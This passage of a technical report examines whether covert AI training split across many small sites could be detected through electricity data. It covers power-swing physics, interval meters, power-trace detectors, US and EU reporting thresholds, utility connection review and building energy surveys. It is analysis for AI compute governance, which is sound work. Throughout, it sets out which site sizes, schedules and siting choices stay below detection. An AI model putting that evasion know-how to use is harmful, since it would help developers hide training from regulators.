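| 1 MW | 670 | 350 kW | 0.0007% | 1.2% |
| 100 kW | 67 | 35 kW | 0.00007% | 0.12% |

The power draw of a 300-megawatt site therefore swings by about half as much as the plant in Florida did. A one-megawatt site swings by about a 600th as much, which is no threat to turbines or long transmission lines. The swing could still be noticeable on the site's own distribution line. Thirty-five kilowatts is like a dozen electric kettles switching on and off together every second, which might make lights flicker in nearby buildings on the same transformer. None of these studies measured that effect at so small a site.

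The estimate is less reliable for the smallest sites because the depth of the power swing depends on how much the chips communicate. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 running at about 370 watts, and each training step changed its draw by only about 0.4%, since it had no other chips to wait for. A site with 67 chips lies between that case and the production trace. Newer hardware packs more power into fewer machines. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that a rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, so a one-megawatt site would hold about four racks and a 100-kilowatt site less than half of one.

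### Whether distant sites swing together

The sites in a divided run may pause at the same time or at different times, depending on how often they exchange updates. In the worst case for Epoch AI's design with 23 large sites, every chip waits for a quarter of a second after each five-second step. If power draw fell by 35% during each wait, the combined draw of 10 gigawatts would dip by 3.5 gigawatts every five seconds (0.2 hertz), unless the operator smoothed it. Dividing a run this way spreads the dips over a wider area of the grid without reducing their combined size.

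In low-communication training, the chips within a site still wait for one another at every step, so each site's power should still swing rapidly. But no signal keeps the steps of different sites aligned between exchanges, and differences in hardware and temperature would soon put them out of sync. The usual rule for adding fluctuations, which Kimpson and colleagues also apply, is that synchronized swings grow in proportion to the number of sources, N, while independent ones grow as the square root of N. A hundred one-megawatt sites would together swing by 35 megawatts if they were synchronized and by about 3.5 megawatts if they were independent. A grid operator would see an even smaller swing if the sites were on different grids.

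Exchanging updates might cause a slower change in power draw that the sites share. If the chips in the INTELLECT-1 run idled during its seven-minute exchanges, every site's power draw would have dropped at roughly the same time, once every 45 minutes. Exchanging updates in the background would shrink or remove this dip.

It is reasonable to infer from how low-communication training works that distant sites lose their common rhythm, but this has not been measured. None of the traces described here comes from a low-communication run. The production trace comes from a single tightly synchronized job, the public data sets come from small groups of servers, and Kimpson and colleagues leave out training that abandons synchronized steps. Measurements are scarce even for large data centers. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) models the load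 partly because real-world data on its fluctuations are lacking.

### What an interval meter records

An interval meter averages over everything that happens between two readings. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare planned and actual use at intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Averaging over a period of τ seconds multiplies the size of a swing with frequency f by

|sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|.

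This factor can't exceed 1 ÷ (π × f × τ). For one swing a second and a 15-minute interval, that is 1 ÷ (π × 900), or 0.035%. The 350-kilowatt swing of a one-megawatt site therefore leaves a variation of at most about 120 watts in the 15-minute readings, well within the error of a billing meter. A longer record doesn't recover the swing, because the meter stores only one number for every 900 cycles.

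Slower events survive in proportion to the share of the interval that they fill:

| Event | Effect on 15-minute readings | Effect on hourly readings |
|---|---|---|
| Swing once a second | at most 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
| One-minute pause for a checkpoint | 2% lower | 0.6% lower |
| Seven-minute exchange every 45 minutes | up to 16% lower, about every third reading | 4–8% lower, varying from hour to hour |
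| Half-hour stop after a failure | about 35% lower in two readings | about 18% lower |
| Start or end of the run | a lasting step | a lasting step |

These figures are calculated for a site whose power draw falls by 35% whenever its chips wait. The one-minute checkpoint and the half-hour stop are hypothetical durations, and a pause that spans two intervals causes a smaller dip in each. If operators switched their servers off after a failure, the draw would fall further.

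The exchange cycle is the most interesting line because it is the only one that comes from dividing the run. A dip every 45 minutes would be easy to see in quarter-hourly readings, and it would occur at the same times at every site in the run. An observer with readings from many addresses could in principle look for buildings whose dips coincide. None of these studies tried this, and it would fail for runs that exchange updates in the background.

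Without such a cycle, the meter shows only a steady draw day and night, a sudden start, a sudden end and perhaps a few interruptions. These features could distinguish the site from many offices and homes, but not from the other buildings with flat loads. Total energy alone also places only a weak limit on how much computation could have run, according to measurements on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

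### Recognizing training from power data

Researchers have built several detectors that recognize training accurately, all using readings taken much more often than a billing meter's. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, and trained a classifier to sort them into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen. Training was recognizable mainly by the drop in power at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model and is limited by its memory.

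Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used the sensors built into Nvidia's chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and other quantities once a second. They ran 1,404 tests on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but it caught only 43–87% of the hardest-to-detect disguised training when it had not learned that type of disguise. An outside observer can't use this method without reliable access to the chips' own readings.

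*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what permitted work, in this case inference and idling, looks like in a particular chip's supply current, and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. It flagged at least 99.9% of training windows and found all 188 episodes of training mixed into inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The detector needs examples of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out idling, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

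The study closest to an outside observer's position is *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which places the sensor at the electrical input of a whole facility. Its detector searches for the rhythm of the training steps. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz relative to the median of the frame. Then it finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

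V = (1 ÷ N) × max(ΣL − λ × ΣJ)

Here N is the number of frames, L is the logarithm of the relative strength along the path, and J counts the frequency steps, each a sixteenth of a hertz, that the path moves between frames. The penalty λ, set to 1, favors a slowly changing rhythm, which training produces, while inference spreads its variation over many frequencies. The path must be able to change frequency because congested links, slow chips and temperature changes alter the length of a training step during a run. When the rhythm varied by 0.4 hertz, the detector found every simulated run, while a test for a fixed frequency found 23%.

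| Source | Sensor | Readings per second | Performance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's cable | 10 million | 97% accuracy | 3% errors of all kinds |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1 | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of windows without training |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's cable | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training windows detected | 1 in 8.8 hours |
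| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility meter, simulated | 2 or more | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | 1% of windows |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in length and in what counts as an error. The facility result is the weakest evidence because it comes from simulated power data. The study had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and it used its own model of inference.

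In all four studies, the observer already knows where the chips are. A probe needs access to a cable inside the server, and the facility meter belongs to an inspector who is monitoring a declared cluster. None of the studies used a utility's billing meter. The facility detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found 33% of runs, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance. A meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes is 1,800 times slower than the detector's minimum.

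A utility could install a faster recorder at an address it already suspected. A recorder at a substation would cover many customers at once, but their combined load would obscure the signal from any one site. A one-megawatt site makes up about 3% of a 30-megawatt substation's load, while the smallest share of a facility's AI load that Kimpson and colleagues tested was 20%.

Continuous monitoring also multiplies false alarms. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false alarm rate per window produces about three false alarms a day at every facility without training. One alarm in 8.8 hours, if that single event is typical, comes to about 1,000 a year for each chip. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining evidence from successive windows. Each window contributes a number that is large if its score would be rare without training, and the system raises an alarm only when the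 product of these numbers passes 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.1% however long monitoring lasts, if the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the system raised three false alarms. It flagged at least 87% of even the hardest-to-detect training runs in the study within a day.

If each of 20,000 buildings had a fast recorder and the 0.1% rate held, about 20 ordinary buildings would trigger a false alarm, compared with up to 100 real sites in the earlier example. But that rate applies to data centers that run inference, and the detector reacts to any strong, regular cycle in its frequency range. According to the detector study, a graphics chip's power controller can produce such a cycle, as can some forms of inference. Ordinary buildings contain motors, pumps and compressors with cycles of their own, and none of the four studies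 tested a detector on them.

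## The sizes at which utilities, grid operators and regulators take notice

Anyone who wants to put a fast recorder on a building's electricity supply first needs the address, and the easiest place to look is in the applications and reports that companies and utilities already have to file. In the United States, most rules written with data centers in mind start at 50 or 75 megawatts per site, several times what an entire training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would draw. In Europe, they start at a few hundred kilowatts. Utilities examine much smaller connections to protect their cables and transformers, but they rarely need to know what the computers are for.

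### Reporting thresholds

The table shows the main rules as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Size | Who reports | What they disclose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas connection standards | 75 MW per site | New or expanded customers of any kind | Control of the site and readiness to build | Law since June 2025, detailed rule drafted in March 2026 |
| Large-load rules of the grid operators for New England, New York and the mid-Atlantic | 50 MW per site | Customers who need high-voltage service | Electrical characteristics, for a connection study | Proposed in November 2026 |
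| NERC registration | 50 MW per site, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more | Owners and operators of computing sites | Electrical models, operating data, records of disturbances | Proposed |
| US federal proposal of 2025 | 20 MW | Large customers of any kind | Data for a connection study | Regional rules took its place |
| Texas load forecasting | 10 MW | Utilities | Expected large loads | In force since March 2026 |
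| EU data-center database | 500 kW of IT power per data center | Operators | Energy and sustainability, equipment, data traffic | In force since 2024 |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW of connected load per data center | Operators | Energy use, efficiency, waste heat | In force, with a change to 500 kW of IT power proposed |
| EU energy audits | 10 terajoules a year per company, about 320 kW on average | Companies of any kind | An energy audit and an action plan | First deadline in 2026 |
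| Annual utility survey of the US Energy Information Administration | No minimum | Utilities | Total sales by type of customer | In force |

Texas has the highest threshold. Its Senate Bill 6 of 2025 applies special connection standards to loads of 75 megawatts or more. According to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, applies that threshold to both factories and data centers, at any voltage. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) describes substantial disclosure and financial obligations in the draft rule that would carry out the law. An applicant would have to prove that it controls the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and put up $50,000 per megawatt as security, according to Particle.news' *Texas Regulators Propose Strict Interconnection Rules for 75‑MW‑Plus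 Power Users* (2026). The security for the smallest project covered would be $3.75 million.

Those charges are meant to deter developers who apply for power they may never use. Requests in ERCOT's queue total more than five times the grid's record demand, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026), so most of the projects will probably never be built. An observer who used the queue to look for training sites would find many false leads, even among the largest loads. Texas also collects information on smaller projects under a separate load-forecasting rule, which has used a threshold of 10 megawatts since March 2026, according to Compute Law Blog.

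The federal government at first proposed a lower figure than Texas. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to standardize connections for loads above 20 megawatts. Hissom (2026) still used that size to describe FERC's response in June 2026. FERC issued six separate orders, one for each regional grid operator under its authority, rather than a national rule (Willkie, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). Each operator had to defend its existing rules or propose new ones. FERC's chairman presented the separate orders as more legally durable than a single rule, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

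FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the one addressed to New England, suggests defining a large load as a new customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected above 69 kilovolts. Most of the comments it cites recommended thresholds between 50 and 100 megawatts, though the Illinois attorney general supported either 20 or 50.

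All six operators had filed their answers by December. PJM, whose grid runs from Illinois to New Jersey, proposed a registry of loads of 50 megawatts or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The registry would set a baseline for each existing site, and PJM would study any increase above it. New England's operator also chose 50 megawatts, but only for loads connected at 60 kilovolts or more. Its threshold applies to gross peak demand, so a data center with its own gas turbines couldn't get below it by counting only the power it buys from the grid. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that applicants would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 deposit, starting in June 2027.

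The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the technical standards that FERC makes binding, took a similar approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) explains that in April 2026 NERC proposed to register any company with at least 1 megawatt of computing that contributed to a connection of 20 megawatts or more at 60 kilovolts. The proposal could have covered a fairly small tenant in a large shared building. In August, NERC raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts and applied them to whole sites.

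Brinckman explains the new figures. NERC expected 79,502 megawatts of data-center load in the United States by the end of 2027. A 50-megawatt threshold covers 86% of that load, while a 75-megawatt threshold would cover 80%. Covering 86% is good for grid reliability, but it leaves out about 11,300 megawatts at smaller sites or lower voltages. An 18-megawatt training run is 0.16% of that remainder.

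The industry approved NERC's standards in a final ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). FERC (2026) had given NERC until December 31 to file them, and *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC sent a proposal in November. Brinckman expected approval in early 2027. The standards cover connection studies, electrical models, operating data, communications and disturbance recorders. NERC's definition of a computing site lists AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services, but operators would report only the site's electrical behavior, not which of these workloads it runs.

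One of the divided runs calculated earlier, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, draws about 24 megawatts at each of ten sites. A 20-megawatt threshold would cover all ten sites, while a 50-megawatt threshold covers none. The smaller run draws about 18 megawatts in total, so it stays below both thresholds even if the developer puts all the chips in one building.

### Lower thresholds in Europe

European rules cover much smaller sites because legislators wrote them to save energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set up the first phase of a rating scheme for data centers. Operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must send information to a European database, according to Arthur Cox's *Data Centres EU Consults on Regulation for Rating Sustainability* (2026). About 49 eight-GPU H100 servers reach that threshold at their rated power.

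The reports cover energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic. They are more useful to someone looking for training than a US connection study is, especially the traffic data, because the sites of a divided run have to exchange updates. But according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, each report covers the previous calendar year and isn't due until May 15. If a site trained from January to March 2026, its figures could be reported as late as May 15, 2027, more than 13 months after the run ended. They would also combine those three months with the site's activity during the rest of the year.

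The Commission wants to use the data for public energy labels. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a revised draft from July 2026, and Philip Lee, an Irish law firm, expects operators to need labels from August 2027. Data centers below 500 kilowatts could take part voluntarily, so their operators could still stay out of the scheme.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act starts lower, at 300 kilowatts of non-redundant connected load, the size of the electrical supply without backup connections. Data centers above that size have strict duties on efficiency, waste heat and reporting, according to *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024), a guide from the German digital industry association Bitkom. The federal cabinet approved an amendment on June 24, 2026, that would raise the threshold to 500 kilowatts of IT power, according to Langer's *EnefG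 Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules* (2026). Parliament must still approve it. The data-center association GDA (2026) welcomed the change because it would bring Germany back to the European level.

The increase is larger than it looks because connected load includes cooling and IT power does not. At a PUE of 1.3, a data center with 500 kilowatts of IT power draws 650 kilowatts in total, so the threshold would more than double. In the earlier calculations, the larger run is divided among 500 sites. Each draws about 480 kilowatts in total and has roughly 320 H100s, whose servers and network equipment are rated at about 450 kilowatts. If these sites were in Germany, all of them would have to report under the 300-kilowatt rule and none under the amended rule. The smaller run's hundred sites, at 180 kilowatts each, are below both thresholds.

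### Statistical surveys

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, surveys utilities every year on how much electricity they sold to homes, businesses and industry. The survey has no minimum customer size, so the figures include even the smallest training site, but only as part of a total for millions of commercial customers.

A survey sent directly to data centers can collect much more detail, such as cooling equipment or the split between computing and other loads. But the agency running it needs a list of operators, which will contain mainly companies already in commercial databases or public records. It also needs legal authority and cooperation. In early 2024, the EIA began a mandatory emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose computers draw power about as steadily as a training site does. It dropped the survey within weeks, after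 an industry group and a mining company sued.

### How a utility examines a new connection

A new load goes through up to four steps, and larger loads go through more of them. The customer first sends a service request with the address, the voltage and the expected peak demand. The utility then checks whether the local transformer can supply the load. For a bigger load, engineers study the feeder, the medium-voltage line that runs from a substation to a neighborhood or industrial area. If the feeder or the substation is too small, the utility plans an upgrade.

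The current determines how far up this chain a load has to go. For the three-phase supply that businesses use, with voltage and current in step, the current is

I = P ÷ (√3 × V),

where P is the power and V the voltage. At 480 volts, a common supply voltage for large US buildings, 300 kilowatts needs about 360 amperes. Twenty megawatts would need 24,000 amperes, which no ordinary building supply can carry. On a 13.2-kilovolt feeder, the same 20 megawatts is 875 amperes, still more than most feeders can carry, since they are typically limited to 400 to 600 amperes. A site of that size needs several feeders of its own or a direct connection to higher voltage.

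The table compares four loads against a 10-megawatt feeder and a 30-megawatt substation. Utilities set their own cut-offs, so the last column describes common practice.

| Load | H100s at 1.5 kW each | Current at 480 volts | Share of feeder | Share of substation | First close look by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 33 | 60 A | 0.5% | 0.2% | A technician, at the service request, if the building needs a new supply |
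| 300 kW | 200 | 360 A | 3% | 1% | A designer who sizes the transformer |
| 2 MW | 1,300 | 2,400 A | 20% | 7% | A planning engineer, in a feeder study |
| 20 MW | 13,000 | 24,000 A | 200% | 67% | Engineers who plan substations and high-voltage lines |

For a 50-kilowatt load, the utility usually checks whether an existing transformer has room. A designer can do this from the records of the other customers on that transformer, and the load has little effect on the rest of the network. A 300-kilowatt load often needs its own transformer, so someone at the utility has to choose one, estimate its cost and check where it can stand. That person learns the address, the size of the load and often the type of business, but a data center of this size would look like an ordinary commercial project.

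A 2-megawatt load uses a fifth of the example feeder's capacity. An engineer has to calculate whether the line would overheat at the yearly peak, whether the voltage would fall too low for customers near the end of the line, and whether fuses and breakers would still work as intended. This is the first size at which a utility has a technical reason to ask about the computers. The engineer needs to know the load's peak, its power factor and how quickly it can change, but doesn't need to treat training as a separate category.

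At 20 megawatts, the site would use two-thirds of the substation's capacity. The utility would probably have to add a transformer or build a new substation, and its planners would negotiate over schedules, costs and guarantees, so they could not treat the project as routine. But the site would still be below the 50-megawatt thresholds that FERC and NERC favor, so it would not have to appear in any federal registry.

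All of this applies to new or enlarged connections. A warehouse or factory may already have a supply of several hundred kilowatts. If a new tenant stays within that capacity, the utility may only change the name on the account, without carrying out a study. Public records of connection requests would then not include the site, but its meter would still record its electricity use.

FERC, the federal regulator, wants more attention to each application. In its New England order, it suggested that a transmission study should take no more than 60 to 90 days and should consider how a large load behaves during disturbances. Such studies are expensive, which is one reason to reserve them for the few customers who can affect the whole grid.

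### Why regional totals do not reveal a divided run

Grid operators publish demand for their whole region, often hourly. ERCOT's record demand, set in August 2023, is 85,508 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag. An 18-megawatt training run would be 0.02% of that, regardless of how many sites it was divided among.

To notice such a small addition, an operator would need to know what demand would have been without it. Day-ahead forecasts are commonly wrong by 1% or more, mainly because of the weather. A 1% error at ERCOT's peak is 855 megawatts, 47 times the run's draw.

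Averaging over many days reduces random error, but too slowly to reveal an 18-megawatt run. If each day's forecast missed by a typical 855 megawatts and the misses were independent, the error in the average of n days would be 855 ÷ √n megawatts. The run would stand out at twice that error only after about 9,000 days, or 25 years. A 240-megawatt run would take about 51 days, which is less than the run's length, but the method would still fail in practice because demand also changes for other reasons. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM forecasts its peak will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, which is about 15 megawatts a day, or the equivalent of the smaller run every 30 hours.

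Forecasting methods make detection even harder. Operators update their models with recent demand, so a load that stays constant for a few weeks, such as a steady training run, becomes part of the baseline for the next forecast.

Dividing a run makes little difference to its visibility in regional totals, because even the 240-megawatt run in one place is hard to find there. A grid operator knows about a large campus from records of its application and the equipment at its connection point, and these records disappear when the load is divided into smaller pieces. A 180-kilowatt site makes up 0.0002% of ERCOT's record demand, 0.6% of the load on a 30-megawatt substation, about 2% of the load on a 10-megawatt feeder and all of the load on its own meter.

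Grid operators also have incomplete information about large sites. FERC was concerned that New England's rules did not require the companies that serve large loads to supply hourly forecasts or live readings. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC examined 33,282 megawatts of operating data-center load and found that existing models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance.

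This lack of knowledge is dangerous because data centers can drop off the grid together. When the voltage dips, many switch to backup supplies within moments, and generators then produce more power than customers are using. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) cites events of this kind in Virginia and Texas. PJM proposed new rules in November 2026 to prevent a repeat of an incident in its region on July 22. If a hundred 180-kilowatt sites disconnected at once, the grid would lose 18 megawatts of demand, which it could easily balance. The authorities therefore have good reason to look more closely at large sites, but almost no reliability reason to lower the threshold to a few hundred kilowatts.

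### What the local utility still knows

The local utility keeps a separate record for each site, listing the account name, service address, contracted capacity (the most the customer may draw), service start date and monthly usage. Business customers often also pay a demand charge based on their highest 15-minute average power draw of the month, so the utility has to record that peak even if it keeps no other detailed data on them.

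Two numbers on the monthly bill are enough to calculate the load factor:

load factor = energy used ÷ (peak × hours in the month).

A site that peaks at 180 kilowatts and uses 128,000 kilowatt-hours in 30 days has a load factor of 99%. An office with the same peak that draws full power for ten hours on each of 22 working days, and nothing otherwise, uses 39,600 kilowatt-hours and has a load factor of 31%. Peak demand and total energy use are enough to tell these two apart without interval data, but they can't distinguish the site from other buildings with flat loads.

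Interval data also gives the dates of the load's start, end and longer interruptions. Comparing it with the contracted capacity shows whether a customer uses most of what it requested. A training site that starts soon after a change of tenant produces a sudden, lasting rise in load, from perhaps 20 kilowatts to 180. The utility might investigate if the transformer were close to its limit or the meter seemed faulty. Otherwise its billing system would send a larger bill.

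These records identify the customer better than the activity at the site. The named customer may be a landlord who rents space to many companies, and the description of the business may be years old. Utilities also treat customer records as confidential, so outsiders may be unable to get them, and the law limits what police can obtain without a warrant or subpoena.

Electricity customers in the United States are also split among roughly 3,000 utilities. If the sites of a divided run are in different service areas, each utility serves at most a few of them and has no reason to compare them with another utility's customers. A common start date could connect the sites, but only for someone with access to all the utilities' records.

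### Counting by site or by owner

Nearly all the thresholds apply to a single site. FERC's suggested definition counts everything at one site, even if it has several grid connections, and NERC's covers one or more buildings at a single location. So an owner can't split a 60-megawatt campus into two 30-megawatt ones by adding a second connection. But two campuses in different counties count separately, even if the same company owns both and uses them for the same training run.

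New York's grid operator has proposed adding up loads that are within two miles of each other, within two electrical buses (connection points on the network) and in the same capacity region, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Neighboring loads strain the same lines and transformers, so engineers have to study them together whoever owns them. Sites that are far apart strain different equipment, so having a common owner doesn't matter for reliability.

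Rules against speculative applications come closer to revealing that several sites share an owner. FERC suggested that applicants for large loads disclose any substantially similar request pending for the same customer, and ERCOT has proposed a comparable requirement. Grid planners want this information because developers apply in several places for a project they intend to build only once. The disclosure would also show that one company was planning several large sites, but it would not cover sites below the large-load threshold.

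The strongest exceptions are in European energy law, where some duties depend on a company's total consumption. The EU requires an energy audit at any enterprise that uses more than 10 terajoules (2.8 million kilowatt-hours) a year, according to csoconnect's *Data centres are becoming Europe’s most-disclosed infrastructure*. Germany's act covers companies above 2.5 million kilowatt-hours, according to Bitkom. LobbyControl's *Recherche BigTech Lobbying EnEfG* reports higher thresholds for a formal energy management system, at 7.5 million kilowatt-hours in Germany and 23.6 million in EU law.

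The smaller 90-day run uses about 40 million kilowatt-hours, so a company that carried out the whole run in Germany would exceed all four figures that year. This would still be true if it divided the run among a hundred sites using about 400,000 kilowatt-hours each, because the law applies to the company's combined use. These rules are therefore better suited to finding a divided run than any threshold in the table that applies to each site separately.

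Company-wide electricity totals also have limits. They depend on which legal entity counts as the company, and a developer that rents space or computing capacity may not be the one that reports the electricity. A run spread over several countries, or over companies with separate owners, would appear as several smaller totals. Energy auditors look for waste, so the auditor of a company with a hundred small computing sites would see how much electricity they use and perhaps how to cool them more cheaply, but would have no duty to ask whether they were training one model. Proposed treaties on AI instead set their thresholds in chips or FLOP, which describe the computing itself but which electricity meters don't record.

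## Surveys of ordinary buildings and data centers that draw similar power

An observer with access to a utility's records could list every customer that draws about as much power as a suspected training site. For a 100-kilowatt site, the list would include supermarkets, nursing homes and shopping centers. For a 10-megawatt site, it would be mainly factories, hospital campuses and other data centers. Building surveys show roughly how long each list would be. The most detailed one for the United States is EIA's Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey. As of May 2026, the newest edition released covers 2018.

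### From annual use to average power

The survey gives electricity use in kilowatt-hours a year. Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, turns this into an average draw in kilowatts. Hospitals with inpatient beds used 65 billion kilowatt-hours, according to EIA's *Total electricity consumption and expenditures, 2018* (2022). The table rounds the number of hospital buildings to 9,000, but their total floor area (2,259 million square feet) divided by their average floor area (264,800 square feet) gives a more precise 8,530. So

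65 billion kWh ÷ 8,530 buildings = 7.6 million kWh per building

7.6 million kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 870 kW.

The next table does the same for other buildings. The figures for nursing homes and malls come from EIA's *Electricity consumption totals and conditional intensities by building activity subcategories, 2018*. The supermarket figures come from LED Lighting Supply, a vendor whose total for food stores matches EIA's.

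| Type of building | Number in the US | Annual use per building | Average draw | Annual use per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 792,000 | 120,000 kWh | 14 kW | 6 kWh |
| Office | 970,000 | 234,000 kWh | 27 kW | 14 kWh |
| Hotel or other lodging | 207,000 | 483,000 kWh | 55 kW | 14 kWh |
| Nursing home (also counted as lodging) | 38,000 | 788,000 kWh | 90 kW | 19 kWh |
| Supermarket or grocery store | about 34,000 | 1.0 million kWh | 114 kW | 54 kWh (all food stores) |
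| Any building with a large cold-storage area | 69,000 | 1.2 million kWh | 142 kW | 24 kWh |
| Hospital with inpatients | 8,500 | 7.6 million kWh | 870 kW | 29 kWh |
| Enclosed shopping mall | about 900 | 8.9 million kWh | 1,010 kW | 12 kWh |

The survey does not list telecom exchanges separately. They presumably fall into its mixed "other" category, whose 108,000 buildings draw an average of 74 kilowatts each. Buildings in this category use 29 kilowatt-hours per square foot, more than twice the average for all commercial buildings.

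Buildings of the same type vary widely around the average. Half of all retail stores use between 4.6 and 12.0 kilowatt-hours per square foot, but the average is 13.5 because a minority use far more than the rest. Some figures also rest on small samples. The standard error for the number of inpatient hospitals is 19%, so the true number could easily be 7,000 or 10,000.

### How many buildings draw the same power

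The survey also sorts buildings by annual use, whatever their purpose. Converted to average draw, its upper bands look like this:

| Average draw | US commercial buildings | Mean within the band | Size of site that falls in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–57 kW | 1,279,000 | 24 kW | 30 kW |
| 57–114 kW | 257,000 | 78 kW | 100 kW |
| 114–571 kW | 188,000 | 226 kW | 180 kW |
| Above 571 kW | 22,000 | 1,260 kW | 1 MW and 10 MW |

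The top band does not separate buildings that average 1 megawatt from those that average 10, but its total electricity use limits how many can average 10 or more. The band's 22,000 buildings use 243 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and each uses at least 5 million. A building that averages 10 megawatts uses 87.6 million, so at most about 1,600 buildings can be that large, and only if all the others use only the 5 million minimum. If the number of buildings keeps falling with size at about the rate that the upper bands imply, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 average more than 1 megawatt and between 100 and 400 average more than 10. These are extrapolations, and the second is especially rough.

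Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give a higher count than these surveys in *How to Catch a GPU*, which examines at what size each method of finding hidden AI hardware stops working. They write that a continuous load of 100 kilowatts fits among millions of mid-size US customers with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock operations. But only 467,000 commercial buildings average more than 57 kilowatts, and most of them close at night. The counts may differ because the EIA table they cite sorts buildings by floor area rather than electricity use. Their conclusion that power draw alone can't single out a 100-kilowatt site still holds, since nobody could visit several hundred thousand buildings.

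An observer who sorts customers by annual use can also put a training site in the wrong band, a problem that monthly records avoid. A site that draws 180 kilowatts for 90 days and then stands idle averages only 44 kilowatts over the year, which would place it among 1.3 million buildings instead of 188,000.

Electricity use per square foot can help narrow the search. A 180-kilowatt site that ran all year in an average-sized warehouse (20,600 square feet) would use 77 kilowatt-hours per square foot, 13 times the warehouse average and well above the average for food stores, which use the most per square foot of any building type in the survey. If the site ran for only 90 days, the annual figure would be 19, which is ordinary for a nursing home but still three times the warehouse average. The comparison depends on knowing what the building is used for, and, as with utility records, the description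 may be years out of date. A developer who chose a former food-processing plant would also stand out much less than one who chose a warehouse.

### What the building survey leaves out

The survey excludes factories, farms and homes. The 2012 edition covered buildings of more than 1,000 square feet that devoted over half their floor area to other activities, according to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. Energy Information Administration releases preliminary Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey results*. Counting factories would add to the already enormous number of buildings that draw 30 kilowatts. At 10 megawatts, factories probably outnumber commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the customers with continuous loads of that size, along with 137 cryptocurrency mines that average 75 megawatts of capacity.

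The survey's size limit would also exclude some small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter shipping container. Such a container has about 300 square feet of floor, so the survey would not count it if it stood on its own.

The data also date from 2018, and in July 2024 EIA was still preparing the questionnaire for the next edition. EIA's *Energy-Related Changes in Office Buildings Following the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports on an exploratory survey done to help prepare it, in which many of the 68 office buildings had fewer people than before. The sample was too small to correct the 2018 figures, but an average office may now draw less than 27 kilowatts. Server rooms and electric-vehicle chargers may have increased the power draw of other buildings.

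An observer also can't use a survey to identify what a particular building contains, because each building in the sample stands for many others and the published tables have no addresses. EIA can estimate how many supermarkets there are and what they use on average, but this tells an observer only that a supermarket would be normal for a 114-kilowatt customer. Finding out whether the customer is a supermarket takes another record or a visit.

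### Which buildings draw power evenly

An observer who looked at when buildings use electricity could rule out most of the buildings in these bands, because electricity use in offices, schools and shops follows their opening hours. The survey records when buildings are open but not their hourly use. About 637,000 buildings never close, and they account for 30% of all commercial electricity use. They use 17 to 20 kilowatt-hours per square foot depending on the region, roughly twice as much as buildings open for 40 to 48 hours a week, according to EIA.

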